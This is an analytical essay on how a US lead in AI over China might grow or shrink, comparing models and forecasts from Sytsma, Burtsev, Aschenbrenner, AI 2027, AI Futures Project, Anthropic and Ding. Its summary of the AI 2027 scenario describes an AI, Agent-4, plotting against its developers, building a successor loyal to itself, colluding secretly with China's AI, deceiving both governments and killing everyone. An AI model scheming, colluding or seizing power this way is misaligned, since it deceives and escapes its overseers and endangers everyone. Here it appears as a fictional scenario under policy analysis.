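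Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models this contest between copying and self-improvement. The model's central number is the yearly rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks by itself. The gap is measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. Sytsma tries rates from −0.30 to 0.50. At −0.30, knowledge spreads quickly and the gap halves in about 2.3 years. At 0.50, the gap doubles in about 1.4 years, which would take a leader from 2.8 times ahead to eight times ahead.

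Sytsma bases the 0.50 figure on Eth and Davidson's work. He assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. The last two assumptions are guesses, chosen for simplicity. The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If China does the same six months later, much of the difference in growth rates disappears, so 0.50 fits the months before China automates better than the years after.

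Sytsma also gives a leader the same six-month head start in several scenarios and follows each for 20 years. When progress stalls, the follower catches up. When AI improves itself, the gap grows rapidly. But the income gap grows almost as much when AI doesn't improve itself and technology spreads quickly, provided that wide use of AI produces data that improves it, and better AI leads to wider use. Sytsma calls this a flywheel. A lead could therefore compound even if AI research crosses no threshold, and the country with the most users might gain more than the country with the best laboratory.

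### When both sides learn from each other

Copying is usually described as something the follower does to the leader. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers what happens when improvements flow in both directions. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number from the study of epidemics, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. In AI research, the number is:

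R = χ*a* ÷ σ

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, and the effect fades if R is below 1.

Extra money or chips can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress alone doesn't show that a laboratory has crossed the threshold. The length of the development cycle also limits the pace, because a small improvement grows by at most a factor of R each cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the improvement grows by at most half every six months.

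With several laboratories, R depends on how much they learn from each other. Suppose that two similar laboratories each have an R of 0.8, so neither can sustain the loop alone. Let *b* be the gain that the first laboratory gets from the other's improvements, and *c* the gain that flows the other way, on the same scale. Burtsev's model then gives a combined figure of:

R for the pair = 0.8 + √(*bc*)

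If each gains 0.3 from the other, the result is 1.1, and the two laboratories together cross a threshold that neither could cross alone. If only the follower learns, the leader's gain is zero and the result stays at 0.8. But a small return flow is enough to change this, since gains of 0.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other also give 1.1.

American companies learn something from open Chinese models. This complicates forecasts that have an American laboratory reaching self-accelerating research alone. If American companies learn enough this way, cutting all contact could slow the leader's research as well as the follower's. Nobody has measured how much each side learns from the other, so the effect could be important or negligible.

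Burtsev simulates three environments. Closed laboratories with little exchange take 6.1 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while an open ecosystem takes 2.8 years, despite 20% less research effort and a longer feedback delay. Global competition, with more effort and some exchange between blocs, takes 4.5 years. He describes all the strategic parameters as illustrative, and the results depend on them. Each figure is also the time the first laboratory takes to reach superintelligence, so it doesn't show how far behind the others are. The simulations therefore show that sharing can make everyone faster, but not that it makes the race closer.

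### Keeping the best model secret

The leader could deal with fast followers by using its best models only for its own research and selling weaker models, specialised ones, or products that its AI has made. It would have another reason to do this if automated research needed so many chips that it could not spare any for customers.

Suppose again that the Chinese laboratory needs three months to copy a released model. If the American laboratory holds every model back for three months, copying leaves the Chinese laboratory six months behind, the same position its own research would leave it in if it had equal chips. The American laboratory's advantage at month 18 rises from 17 times back to 74 times. A longer delay would not increase this advantage, because the Chinese laboratory would get further with its own AI researchers than by copying. Secrecy is more valuable against a follower that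 is short of chips, because it depends more on copying.

Secrecy also prevents a follower from using the leader's best model to do its research. With access over the internet, the follower wouldn't need to copy the model, and the work would run on the leader's chips. The leader could forbid this, but the ban would be hard to enforce, given how easily Chinese users already buy access to Claude through resellers. Not selling the model is a much more reliable defence.

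But a company that sells nothing has no revenue to spend on chips, and it gives up the user data that drives Sytsma's flywheel. Keeping a model secret also does little to stop departing employees from taking ideas with them. Longer secrecy would make public estimates of the lead even less reliable.

### Stealing the leader's model

Theft defeats this kind of secrecy because a thief can take a model that the leader has never released. If the Chinese laboratory steals the American laboratory's best model at month 12, and has equal chips and equal skill at using it, the two laboratories are level from then on, however fast research accelerates.

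If the Chinese laboratory works at half speed because it has fewer chips, the gap opens again. In the six months after the theft, it makes as much progress as the American laboratory does in three, so by month 18 it is three months behind. In the accelerating case, that is again a 17-fold gap, compared with 420-fold without the theft. A second theft would close the gap again. The Chinese laboratory might also need time to learn how to run the model and to rebuild the methods behind it, although a model that can do AI research could help with both.

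Stolen weights go out of date quickly when research is accelerating. A model stolen at month 12 is 74 times worse than the leader's best by month 18, so a thief that used it without improving it would soon lose most of the benefit. Even so, protecting the weights may matter more than extending the lead by another month or two.

### Whether any small lead is enough

The strongest claim, known as the dominance doctrine, is that whoever crosses the threshold with even a small lead can make that lead insurmountable. Amadori and colleagues cite Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Chinese models were still only six to eight months behind in 2026, but this is a weak test because the self-improvement loop is probably not self-sustaining yet.

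As a general rule, the claim is wrong. The table shows how far ahead the leader would be at month 18 under different assumptions.

| Situation | Doublings slow down | Doublings stay constant | Doublings speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month lead, equal chips, no copying | 1.8 | 2.8 | 74 |
| Follower works half as fast | 3.9 | 8 | 420 |
| Follower can copy within three months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 17 |
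| One-month lead, equal chips, no copying | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Large gaps appear by month 18 mainly in the right-hand column, so the claim depends heavily on a level of returns that past research supports but does not establish. The number of chips also affects the pace of research in every column, although the doctrine assumes that AI quality alone determines it.

For a small lead to become insurmountable, all of the following would have to be true:

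- Each doubling keeps coming sooner than the last for long enough to build a large gap, or the leader has so many more chips that it pulls away without this.
- The leader makes advances faster than its competitors can copy them, including the ideas that its employees carry in their heads.
- Nobody steals the leader's best model, or the leader has enough chips to pull away again afterwards.
- The follower has too few chips to repeat the climb, or the leader uses its advantage to stop the follower before it catches up.

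An American laboratory could plausibly meet the condition about chips. Security against theft looks much weaker, since well-resourced states can probably already steal American models. To stop the follower, the leader would have to turn better software into military or economic power and use it against a country with nuclear weapons, all within months, or within a single month if it had a one-month lead and equal chips.

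## How forecasts of the contest depend on the assumed lead

Any forecast of the contest between the United States and China has to assume a lead, a speed-up, a level of security and a supply of Chinese chips. Four well-known American forecasts combine these assumptions differently, and put China anywhere from level with the United States to two years behind. The length of the lead explains less of the disagreement than one might expect, since one of the forecasts reaches two opposite endings from the same two-month lead.

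### What Aschenbrenner got right and wrong

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, and two months later he released *Situational Awareness*. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside it, so he stood to profit if investors believed him.

Aschenbrenner (2024) called it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027. Hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary research.

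Aschenbrenner expected America's better methods to give it, within a few years, the same advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times as big. He did not give the lead in months, but at 13-fold annual growth in effective compute, the rate used earlier, it comes to 11 to 22 months. He thought America would lose this whole lead because security at the laboratories was so poor that China could steal the methods. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might finish first by being less careful.

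He used the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do in war. An American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thought a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. If the intelligence explosion was fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. But the comparison leaves out the time needed for manufacturing. The coalition had spent years building its weapons before the war, and a country with designs for far more advanced weapons would still have to build them.

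Some of Aschenbrenner's essay has held up well. He wondered in a footnote why the US still let China buy high-bandwidth memory, and the US government banned the sales six months later. He was also right that American methods would leak. His date for AGI could still prove correct, although METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was a doubling of the pace, far short of ten times. Within two months of the essay's release, Kannegieter (2024) objected that its claims about imminent AGI depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

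He was too optimistic about Chinese chips. He argued that China could already make chips good enough for the largest AI projects, and had a reasonable chance of making them in bulk within a few years. He expected electricity to be the main constraint, which would favor China, since it had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. But an analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese laboratories say that a shortage of chips is holding them back.

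He also warned that America would leak its key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months unless it locked down its laboratories. That period ended in June 2026, with Chinese models still six to eight months behind. Either China did not get the most important secrets, or getting them was not enough for it to catch up.

### AI 2027 and its two-month lead

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its "research multiplier" is how much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. In the story, algorithms account for about half of all progress and extra compute for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall AI progress about five times as fast.

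| Date in the story | China's lag | American multiplier | Chinese multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | About 1.5 | Not given |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 25 | 10 |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | 250 | Not given |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | Not given | Not given |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Slight | 200 | 150 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, China closes most of the gap by theft. In February 2027, its spies use an insider's login to reach the servers that run Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. They copy about 4% of the weights from each of 25 servers and finish in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from the internet.

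DeepCent is still slower after the theft. By August it has 10% of the world's AI compute to OpenBrain's 20%, and it does research at half OpenBrain's pace. OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 10 in June to 25 in August, so DeepCent's two-month lag amounts to something like 20 to 50 months of ordinary research on algorithms. The six-month lag in mid-2026 amounted to about nine months. China is therefore further behind in what its AI can do than it was a year earlier, even though its lag in calendar time is much shorter.

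OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of ten has to decide whether to keep using it, and those who want to continue point out that DeepCent is only two months behind. The story branches depending on how two of the members vote.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue. China falls three months behind and offers large concessions in exchange for a pause. The Americans refuse because they are winning. But Agent-4 has built a successor loyal to itself, and the successor makes a secret deal with China's AI, which is also disloyal. The two AIs persuade both countries to build robot armies and then to accept a false peace. In 2030 the AI that replaces them kills everyone.

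In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6 to 4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a safer model with a multiplier of only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. As a result, America loses its whole lead by December. But the President forces the other American companies to sell OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain then has five times as much compute as DeepCent and slowly pulls ahead again. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40%. America's AI ends up loyal to the small group of officials and executives that oversees it, while China's AI betrays its own government.

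The two-month lead does not decide who wins in either ending. In the race ending, America keeps its lead but loses control of its AI. It gives up the lead in the slowdown ending and still wins because of its chips. The lead matters because people use it as a reason not to stop.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues don't recommend either course, and they thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. So far the story's timing has been fairly accurate. CAISI estimated a six-month lag for the summer of 2026, the same as in the story. The story also has AI tripling the pace of algorithmic research by January 2027, which would roughly double the pace of overall progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic three months earlier was also about double, although AI probably caused most of that speed-up, not all of it.

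The story has been less accurate about China. It has Beijing starting to merge the country's AI research in mid-2026 and moving most new chips to a single site. In reality, China's best models that year came from competing companies, many of which rented chips abroad.

The race between American companies is also closer than in the story, where OpenBrain is well ahead of its domestic rivals. A later variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, has two other American companies only one month behind the leader. A company with a one-month lead that paused for safety would lose that lead to its American rivals before China caught up.

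### How a fivefold advantage becomes three to six months

In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project defends the scenario against readers who thought it underestimated China. It gives the United States about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, yet expects China to stay only three to six months behind through 2028. (The story itself is less steady, since China gets to within two months and then draws level in one ending.)

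The lead is small because AI Futures Project assumes that China will concentrate its chips much better than America does. It gives a single Chinese project 10% of the world's compute and the leading American company 15% to 20%, so the relevant compute ratio is between 1.5 and 2 rather than 5. By the earlier formula, this gives a lead of two to three months, near the low end of the forecast.

Without that assumption, China's forecast lag is much longer. AI Futures Project estimates that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's compute. If the strongest Chinese company stayed at that level, the same formula would put it 13 or 14 months behind, before accounting for any copying. A decision in Beijing to merge China's laboratories could therefore shorten the lag by about 11 months, which is more than today's entire measured lag.

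AI Futures Project also considers whether Chinese talent could make up for the shortage of chips. In its model, having 1,000 times as many researchers, all as good as the best humans, makes progress only 25 times as fast, because everyone is waiting for compute. It concludes that having two to four times as many talented people would barely matter, but this understates the effect. If the relationship is a simple power law, those figures imply that a fourfold increase would almost double the pace. Human talent will matter much less once AI does the research, but China could use it to catch up before then.

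AI Futures Project's forecast of an American win depends even more on the intelligence explosion happening soon. If export controls are weakly enforced, the group expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If they are strongly enforced, it thinks America could have a large lead in 2027 and keep it until 2035 or later. AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if the explosion came in the 2030s, because it would have its own chips and plenty of electricity.

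### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper of 14 May 2026 describes two scenarios. In the first, the United States tightens its export controls and stops distillation. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, so China reaches the 2028 American level only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States leaves the gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

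When Anthropic wrote the paper, it estimated the US lead to be "at least several months," so its bad scenario is roughly a continuation of the present situation. The scenario is bad mostly because China adopts slightly worse models faster, in its economy and its armed forces, and sells cheap AI services to much of the world.

Anthropic gives no calculation for the lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites a study's estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened the controls. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that ratio gives a lead of 11 months, just short of Anthropic's range. At fivefold growth, the lead would be 18 months. To reach 24 months at 13-fold growth, America would need 169 times as much compute as China. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and more automated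 researchers. That could well be true, but then the upper part of the range depends on automated research widening the lead.

The timetable is demanding too. If China was about seven months behind in May 2026, it would have to progress at less than half the American pace from then on to be 24 months behind by the end of 2028. That would take something close to a collapse in Chinese progress. To be 12 months behind, China would only need to progress about a sixth more slowly than the United States, which looks achievable, especially with the new limits on rented chips and distillation.

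Anthropic's recommendations cover smuggled chips, rented chips, chipmaking equipment and distillation, but omit the theft of model weights, which is how China catches up in *AI 2027*.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it asks for, because they would weaken the Chinese companies whose cheaper models compete with its own. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. This doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it is a good reason to want to see the calculation behind it.

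Anthropic is more careful about what a lead can achieve than critics of its paper sometimes acknowledge. It writes that calling the competition a "race" can give "the false impression that there is a finish line". It expects a continuing contest over the quality of models, their adoption at home, their spread abroad, and political stability. It considers model quality the most important of these, but accepts that China could make up for worse models by adopting them more effectively. This is hard to reconcile with its description of 2026 as a likely "breakaway opportunity", because if there is no finish line, a country that misses the opportunity can presumably still compete.

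### Ding's objections, and a contest that adoption decides

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded and compares Anthropic's confidence in them to religious dogma.

Ding first questions the predicted date for transformative AI. In January 2025, Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper forecasts it for 2028. Ding says he has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

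Ding's more important objection is that general-purpose technologies spread slowly. Anthropic claims that a government could field a new military ability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to spread through economies and armed forces. Electricity changed armies gradually, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. If AI follows the same pattern, a lead of six months or even two years will make little difference to national power, and the advantage will go to the country that gets more of its firms and agencies to use AI well.

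Ding doubts that China would win that contest. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has large cloud companies. So if both countries had equally good models, the United States might still benefit more from them. Anthropic assumes the opposite in its second scenario.

Ding also thinks the American and Chinese AI industries are not separate. For example, the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model made by Moonshot.

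Factories, like adoption, could outweigh a lead in models. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, even after AI systems can design new robots at superhuman speed, America has to convert car factories to build them, and starts with about 100,000 robots a month. China makes far more cars than America does. If production decided the contest, China might make up for getting its model six months late by having many more factories to use it in.

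A reader who admired Ding's book replied under the article that he had not taken seriously the chance of massive improvement in a short time, and had nearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. The criticism is fair, although Ding does briefly discuss the possibility. He points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's work, and they had to reorganise their own jobs around it. He expects a whole economy or army to take much longer to adapt.

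But an AI company doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI, as the rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effect on the balance of power, giving the other side time to catch up, but it would not stop a laboratory from crossing the threshold. Ding's argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that a short lead brings lasting dominance than against the claim that AI research will soon speed itself up.

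### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | American lead | Speed-up of research | Security of American models | Chinese compute | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Large, unless China steals the methods | 10 times | Very poor | Could match America's in a few years | America, if it locks down its laboratories |
| *AI 2027*, race | 2 to 3 months | 25 times, later 250 | China steals one model | Half the leading US company's | The AIs |
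| *AI 2027*, slowdown | 2 months, then none, then slight | 20 times, later 200 | China steals one model, then security improves | A fifth of the merged US project's | America, or a small group of Americans |
| AI Futures Project, *Why America Wins* | 3 to 6 months | Up to 25 times | Methods leak and China steals weights | A fifth of America's, but pooled | America, if it happens before the 2030s |
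| Anthropic, first scenario | 12 to 24 months | Large, no figure | Distillation mostly blocked, theft not covered | About an eleventh of America's | Democracies |
| Anthropic, second scenario | A few months | Large, no figure | Distillation continues | Weak at home, but helped by American chips | Nobody yet, but China gains through adoption |
| Ding | Matters little | Adoption is slow in any case | Matters little | Controls may push China to build its own chips | No forecast, but America adopts technology better |

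Each forecast in the table combines several assumptions, so it is hard to tell which of them most affect the result. Changing one assumption at a time makes this clearer.

| Conclusion | If the lead is half as long | If China steals the best model | If research does not accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: a healthy lead brings victory and time for safety | Weaker | Reverses | Reverses |
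| *AI 2027*: if America races, the AIs take over | Holds | Holds | Reverses |
| *AI 2027*: America can slow down and still win | Weaker | Probably reverses | No longer needs to slow down |
| *Why America Wins*: America stays narrowly ahead | Holds | Weaker | Reverses in the 2030s |
| Anthropic: tighter controls bring a commanding lead | Mostly reverses | Reverses for a year or more | Weaker |
| Ding: adoption matters more than the lead | Holds | Holds | Holds |

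Halving the assumed lead would weaken Anthropic's forecast most. Its 12 to 24 months would become 6 to 12, and America's current lead is already at the bottom of that range. Aschenbrenner's two years would become one, which still leaves room for the six-month safety delay he thought might be necessary. In *AI 2027*, a one-month lead would leave America slightly behind China after its slowdown instead of level, but America would still have five times China's compute to help it catch up. The bigger danger is that the committee would probably never vote to slow down if China were only one month behind.

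*AI 2027* already includes one theft of a model. If China also stole Agent-4 in September 2027, the race ending would change little, because both countries lose control of their AI anyway. The slowdown ending could turn out very differently. In that ending, OpenBrain gives up a model with a multiplier of 70 for one with a multiplier of 20. China, running Agent-4 on half as many chips, might still manage 35, and could pull well ahead before America had merged its companies. China would not necessarily win, because Agent-4 was plotting against its users. But theft is more dangerous to a leader that slows down, because the thief can keep using the model that the leader has stopped using.

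Theft would also immediately erase the long lead in Anthropic's first scenario. America would keep its advantage in chips, but it would need at least a year to rebuild a 12-month lead.

Assuming that AI does not accelerate AI research reverses the most conclusions. Without that acceleration, superintelligence does not arrive in 2027, so nobody loses control of it then, and the military does not make a century of progress in a decade, as Aschenbrenner forecasts. The narrow American victory forecast by AI Futures Project becomes a contest in the 2030s, when it expects China to have far more chips of its own. Anthropic's forecast holds up better, because an advantage in chips also produces a lead when research moves at its ordinary pace. By the earlier formula, 11 times the compute still gives a lead of 11 months. But that lead would then mean getting each new generation of models about a year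 earlier, which China could offset by making better use of the previous generation.

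## The case for racing and the objections to it

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for pacing, reporters asked President Trump whether the AI industry needed stricter rules or a slower pace. Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026) quotes him as saying that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins." Later that month, he said at a White House event that the race would have a winner and a loser and no second place, according to MK's *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). He didn't say when the race would end or what would count as winning.

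### What the advocates of racing argue

Others argue that if self-improving AI lets the leader pull away, a country that is behind when somebody first builds it may never catch up. Nobody knows when that will happen, so any month of delay could be decisive. If America holds back, an authoritarian state could still gain that lead. On this view, even people who are frightened of superintelligence should want America to build it first.

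The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI". Security officials have made similar arguments. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Amodei fears China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

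David Sacks, who left his White House job in March 2026, applies the argument to regulation. In August he attacked a plan for a body that would test and approve models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers. He said federal regulators take years to approve drugs and aircraft, and "China's gonna win if we do this" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article that admires him). A month later he told CBS News that if American companies paused all development, the Chinese would "race ahead" (reported in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*).

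According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Sacks said that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down if their unreleased models are truly dangerous, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it. This position is hard to reconcile with his warning about China. If a pause would let China race ahead, that would be true whether a regulator ordered the pause or the two companies agreed to it.

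The case for racing needs several things to be true at once. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims:

- AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage.
- It would be good for the United States to be the country that gets it.
- The United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort.
- Trying to get it is still America's best option after other countries react.

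Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the others for granted. The third and fourth are by far the weakest, because they depend on how long a lead lasts, what a country can do with it and how its rivals respond.

### Whether the lead would last

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, describes the doctrine behind much American policy as "win first, tidy up later". The doctrine holds that every month gained by moving faster is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri argues that this makes no sense if rivals catch up within months, because a country would be accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

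His main evidence is how quickly Chinese models closed the gap on public tests. On Arena, the best American model's lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Meanwhile, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion.

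Like other percentage gaps, these make the lead look more fragile than it was. The gap was six to eight months in 2026, about the same as Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025. Each American model loses its advantage within a year or so, but American companies have kept replacing it with a better one. Abiri is right that no single breakthrough gives a lasting lead, but that doesn't mean the overall lead is about to disappear.

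Advocates of racing say that chips make this lead different from earlier ones, because a competitor that copies a method still needs data centres to run it. In *AI slow down*, Kumari (2026) reports that Amodei thinks tighter chip controls and better security could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Abiri replies that the gap was shrinking even when America had a tenfold advantage in compute, and that the controls pushed Chinese companies to use their chips more efficiently.

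Chips could sustain a US lead of about a year for a long time, but they would make it permanent only if automated research produced advances faster than China could copy them.

The argument about chips mostly supports export controls rather than less regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules then under discussion would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as big as China's, it could still train one about 9.8 times as big under these rules. The table compares this effect with those of chip smuggling and chip sales, using the blog's figures and the earlier formula at 13-fold annual growth.

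| Change | American advantage in compute | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | From 10 to 9.8 times | 3 days shorter |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | From 31 to 10 times | 5 months shorter |
| America sells China advanced chips | From 10 to 2 times | 7.5 months shorter |

The last two rows start from forecasts of the compute each country would add in 2026, so the lead would shrink by this much only if the same ratios continued for years. The cost of safety rules is also an estimate, and a stricter law would cost more. But the difference between days and months is large enough that it would remain even if these estimates were far off.

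Sacks opposed strict safety rules and also worked to loosen chip export controls. That combination is strange if every month of lead matters. It makes more sense if winning means, as he has said, a world that runs on American technology, because selling chips abroad would help bring that about. But a contest for customers has no threshold after which the loser can never catch up, so he can't use such a threshold to argue that every month counts.

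His worry about queues is more serious than the worry about costs. If every model had to wait three months for approval, American companies would lose three months of sales and have less money for chips. But their researchers could still use each model during the wait, so an approval rule would threaten the lead in automated research mainly if it also covered internal use.

### Turning better models into power

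Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that "leading in AI" can mean many things. One country could have the best model while the other had more robots, better cyber defences or more AI in its factories. To use drones in a war, a country whose model scores higher on benchmarks would still have to find the minerals, make the parts, train the crews and move the drones to where they are needed.

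It is tempting to conclude that a lead of months is useless because weapons take years to build. But the follower has to build its weapons too. If both countries take equally long, the leader's weapons arrive first by the same margin as its model did. In general:

lead in weapons = lead in models + follower's time to field them − leader's time to field them

The table applies this to a seven-month American lead in AI models. The times are invented and based on the assumption that China builds factories and weapons faster than America does.

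| Kind of weapon | American time | Chinese time | Who has it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software for cyberattacks | 1 month | 1 month | America, by 7 months |
| A weapon that needs new factories | 36 months | 24 months | China, by 5 months |
| The same weapon, if AI makes production ten times as fast | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | America, by about 6 months |

Three years is a fairly optimistic figure for developing a new weapon. The Manhattan Project took about that long in wartime with almost unlimited money. The F-35 fighter took nearly 14 years from the main contract award to the first operational squadron. In the second row, China would have had an equally good model for 29 months by the time the first American weapon was ready.

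The case for racing is strongest if AI speeds up manufacturing and military procurement as well as research. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that sceptics such as the political scientist James Fearon expect manufacturing and procurement to remain slow even if the designs are excellent. Cyberattacks are the most plausible way to use a short lead because software needs no factory.

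The leader would then have about seven months to turn its advantage into something lasting. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through. Either would weaken the nuclear deterrent that protects a country from coercion. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat both, even if the leader had a superintelligence.

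Powerful countries have often failed to control much weaker ones. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States could not install or keep the governments it wanted. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 is a closer comparison, and the Soviet Union still didn't accept American terms. Superintelligence might be far more useful than the few bombs the United States had at first, but a leader would also have to be willing to use its advantage before it ran out.

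A short lead seems even less likely to bring lasting economic dominance. Kumari cites a measurement firm's finding that some Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at roughly a fifth of the cost of American models. Customers with those tasks have little reason to pay more for a model that is seven months ahead. American models kept their advantage on the hardest tasks, which probably include much of AI research. That advantage could earn their makers a great deal of money without shutting Chinese companies out of the market.

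### Whether a rival would wait

If China believed that an American lead was about to become permanent, it would have a strong reason to act first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time.

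The reasoning is that no great power can tolerate a rival's superintelligence. The rival may use it to dominate everyone else, or may lose control of it, in which case everyone may die. So a state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence will sabotage the project. It could start with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack data centres or their power supply with malware, and finally bomb them. Because each side expects sabotage, neither tries to build superintelligence. The three writers want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war.

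If this is right, a bigger lead is more dangerous for the country that holds it, because it gives the rival more reason to attack. Advocates of racing make the problem worse when they say the winner will dominate forever. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became durable.

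Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that it would come to this. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. Cyberattacks might not be able to stop a large AI programme, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky. But they think a state might take that risk if its rival was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

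Deterrence works poorly when neither side can tell whether the other has crossed the threshold, and this threshold is hard to observe. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, had little confidence about how long the acceleration would last. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less. It might miss the threshold altogether, or mistake an ordinary new model for the start of an intelligence explosion.

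Sabotage might also achieve too little. An attack that set America back three months would halve a six-month lead, but the Americans would still have copies of their models and would start again, probably with better security and much less interest in restraint. The threat of sabotage is therefore a good reason not to race openly for dominance, but it would not reliably prevent such a race.

### Whether China is racing for the same thing

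Chinese leaders describe AI as an area of competition between great powers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, while warning of unprecedented risks. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height" for competition among major powers.

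Beijing has loosened its rules as well. In 2023 it dropped a plan to require licences for all generative AI services, though it kept its content rules and security assessments. Some scholars think it did this partly to help Chinese companies compete.

None of these statements mentions self-improving AI, or a point after which the loser can't catch up. The official summary of Xi's 2025 session stressed self-reliance and practical applications. Astral Codex Ten describes the Chinese plan as "fast follow". China would accept models one or two years behind America's and spend about ten years catching up in chips, while putting AI into robots, drones and factories faster than America does. This account comes mostly from private conversations, but it fits what Chinese officials say in public.

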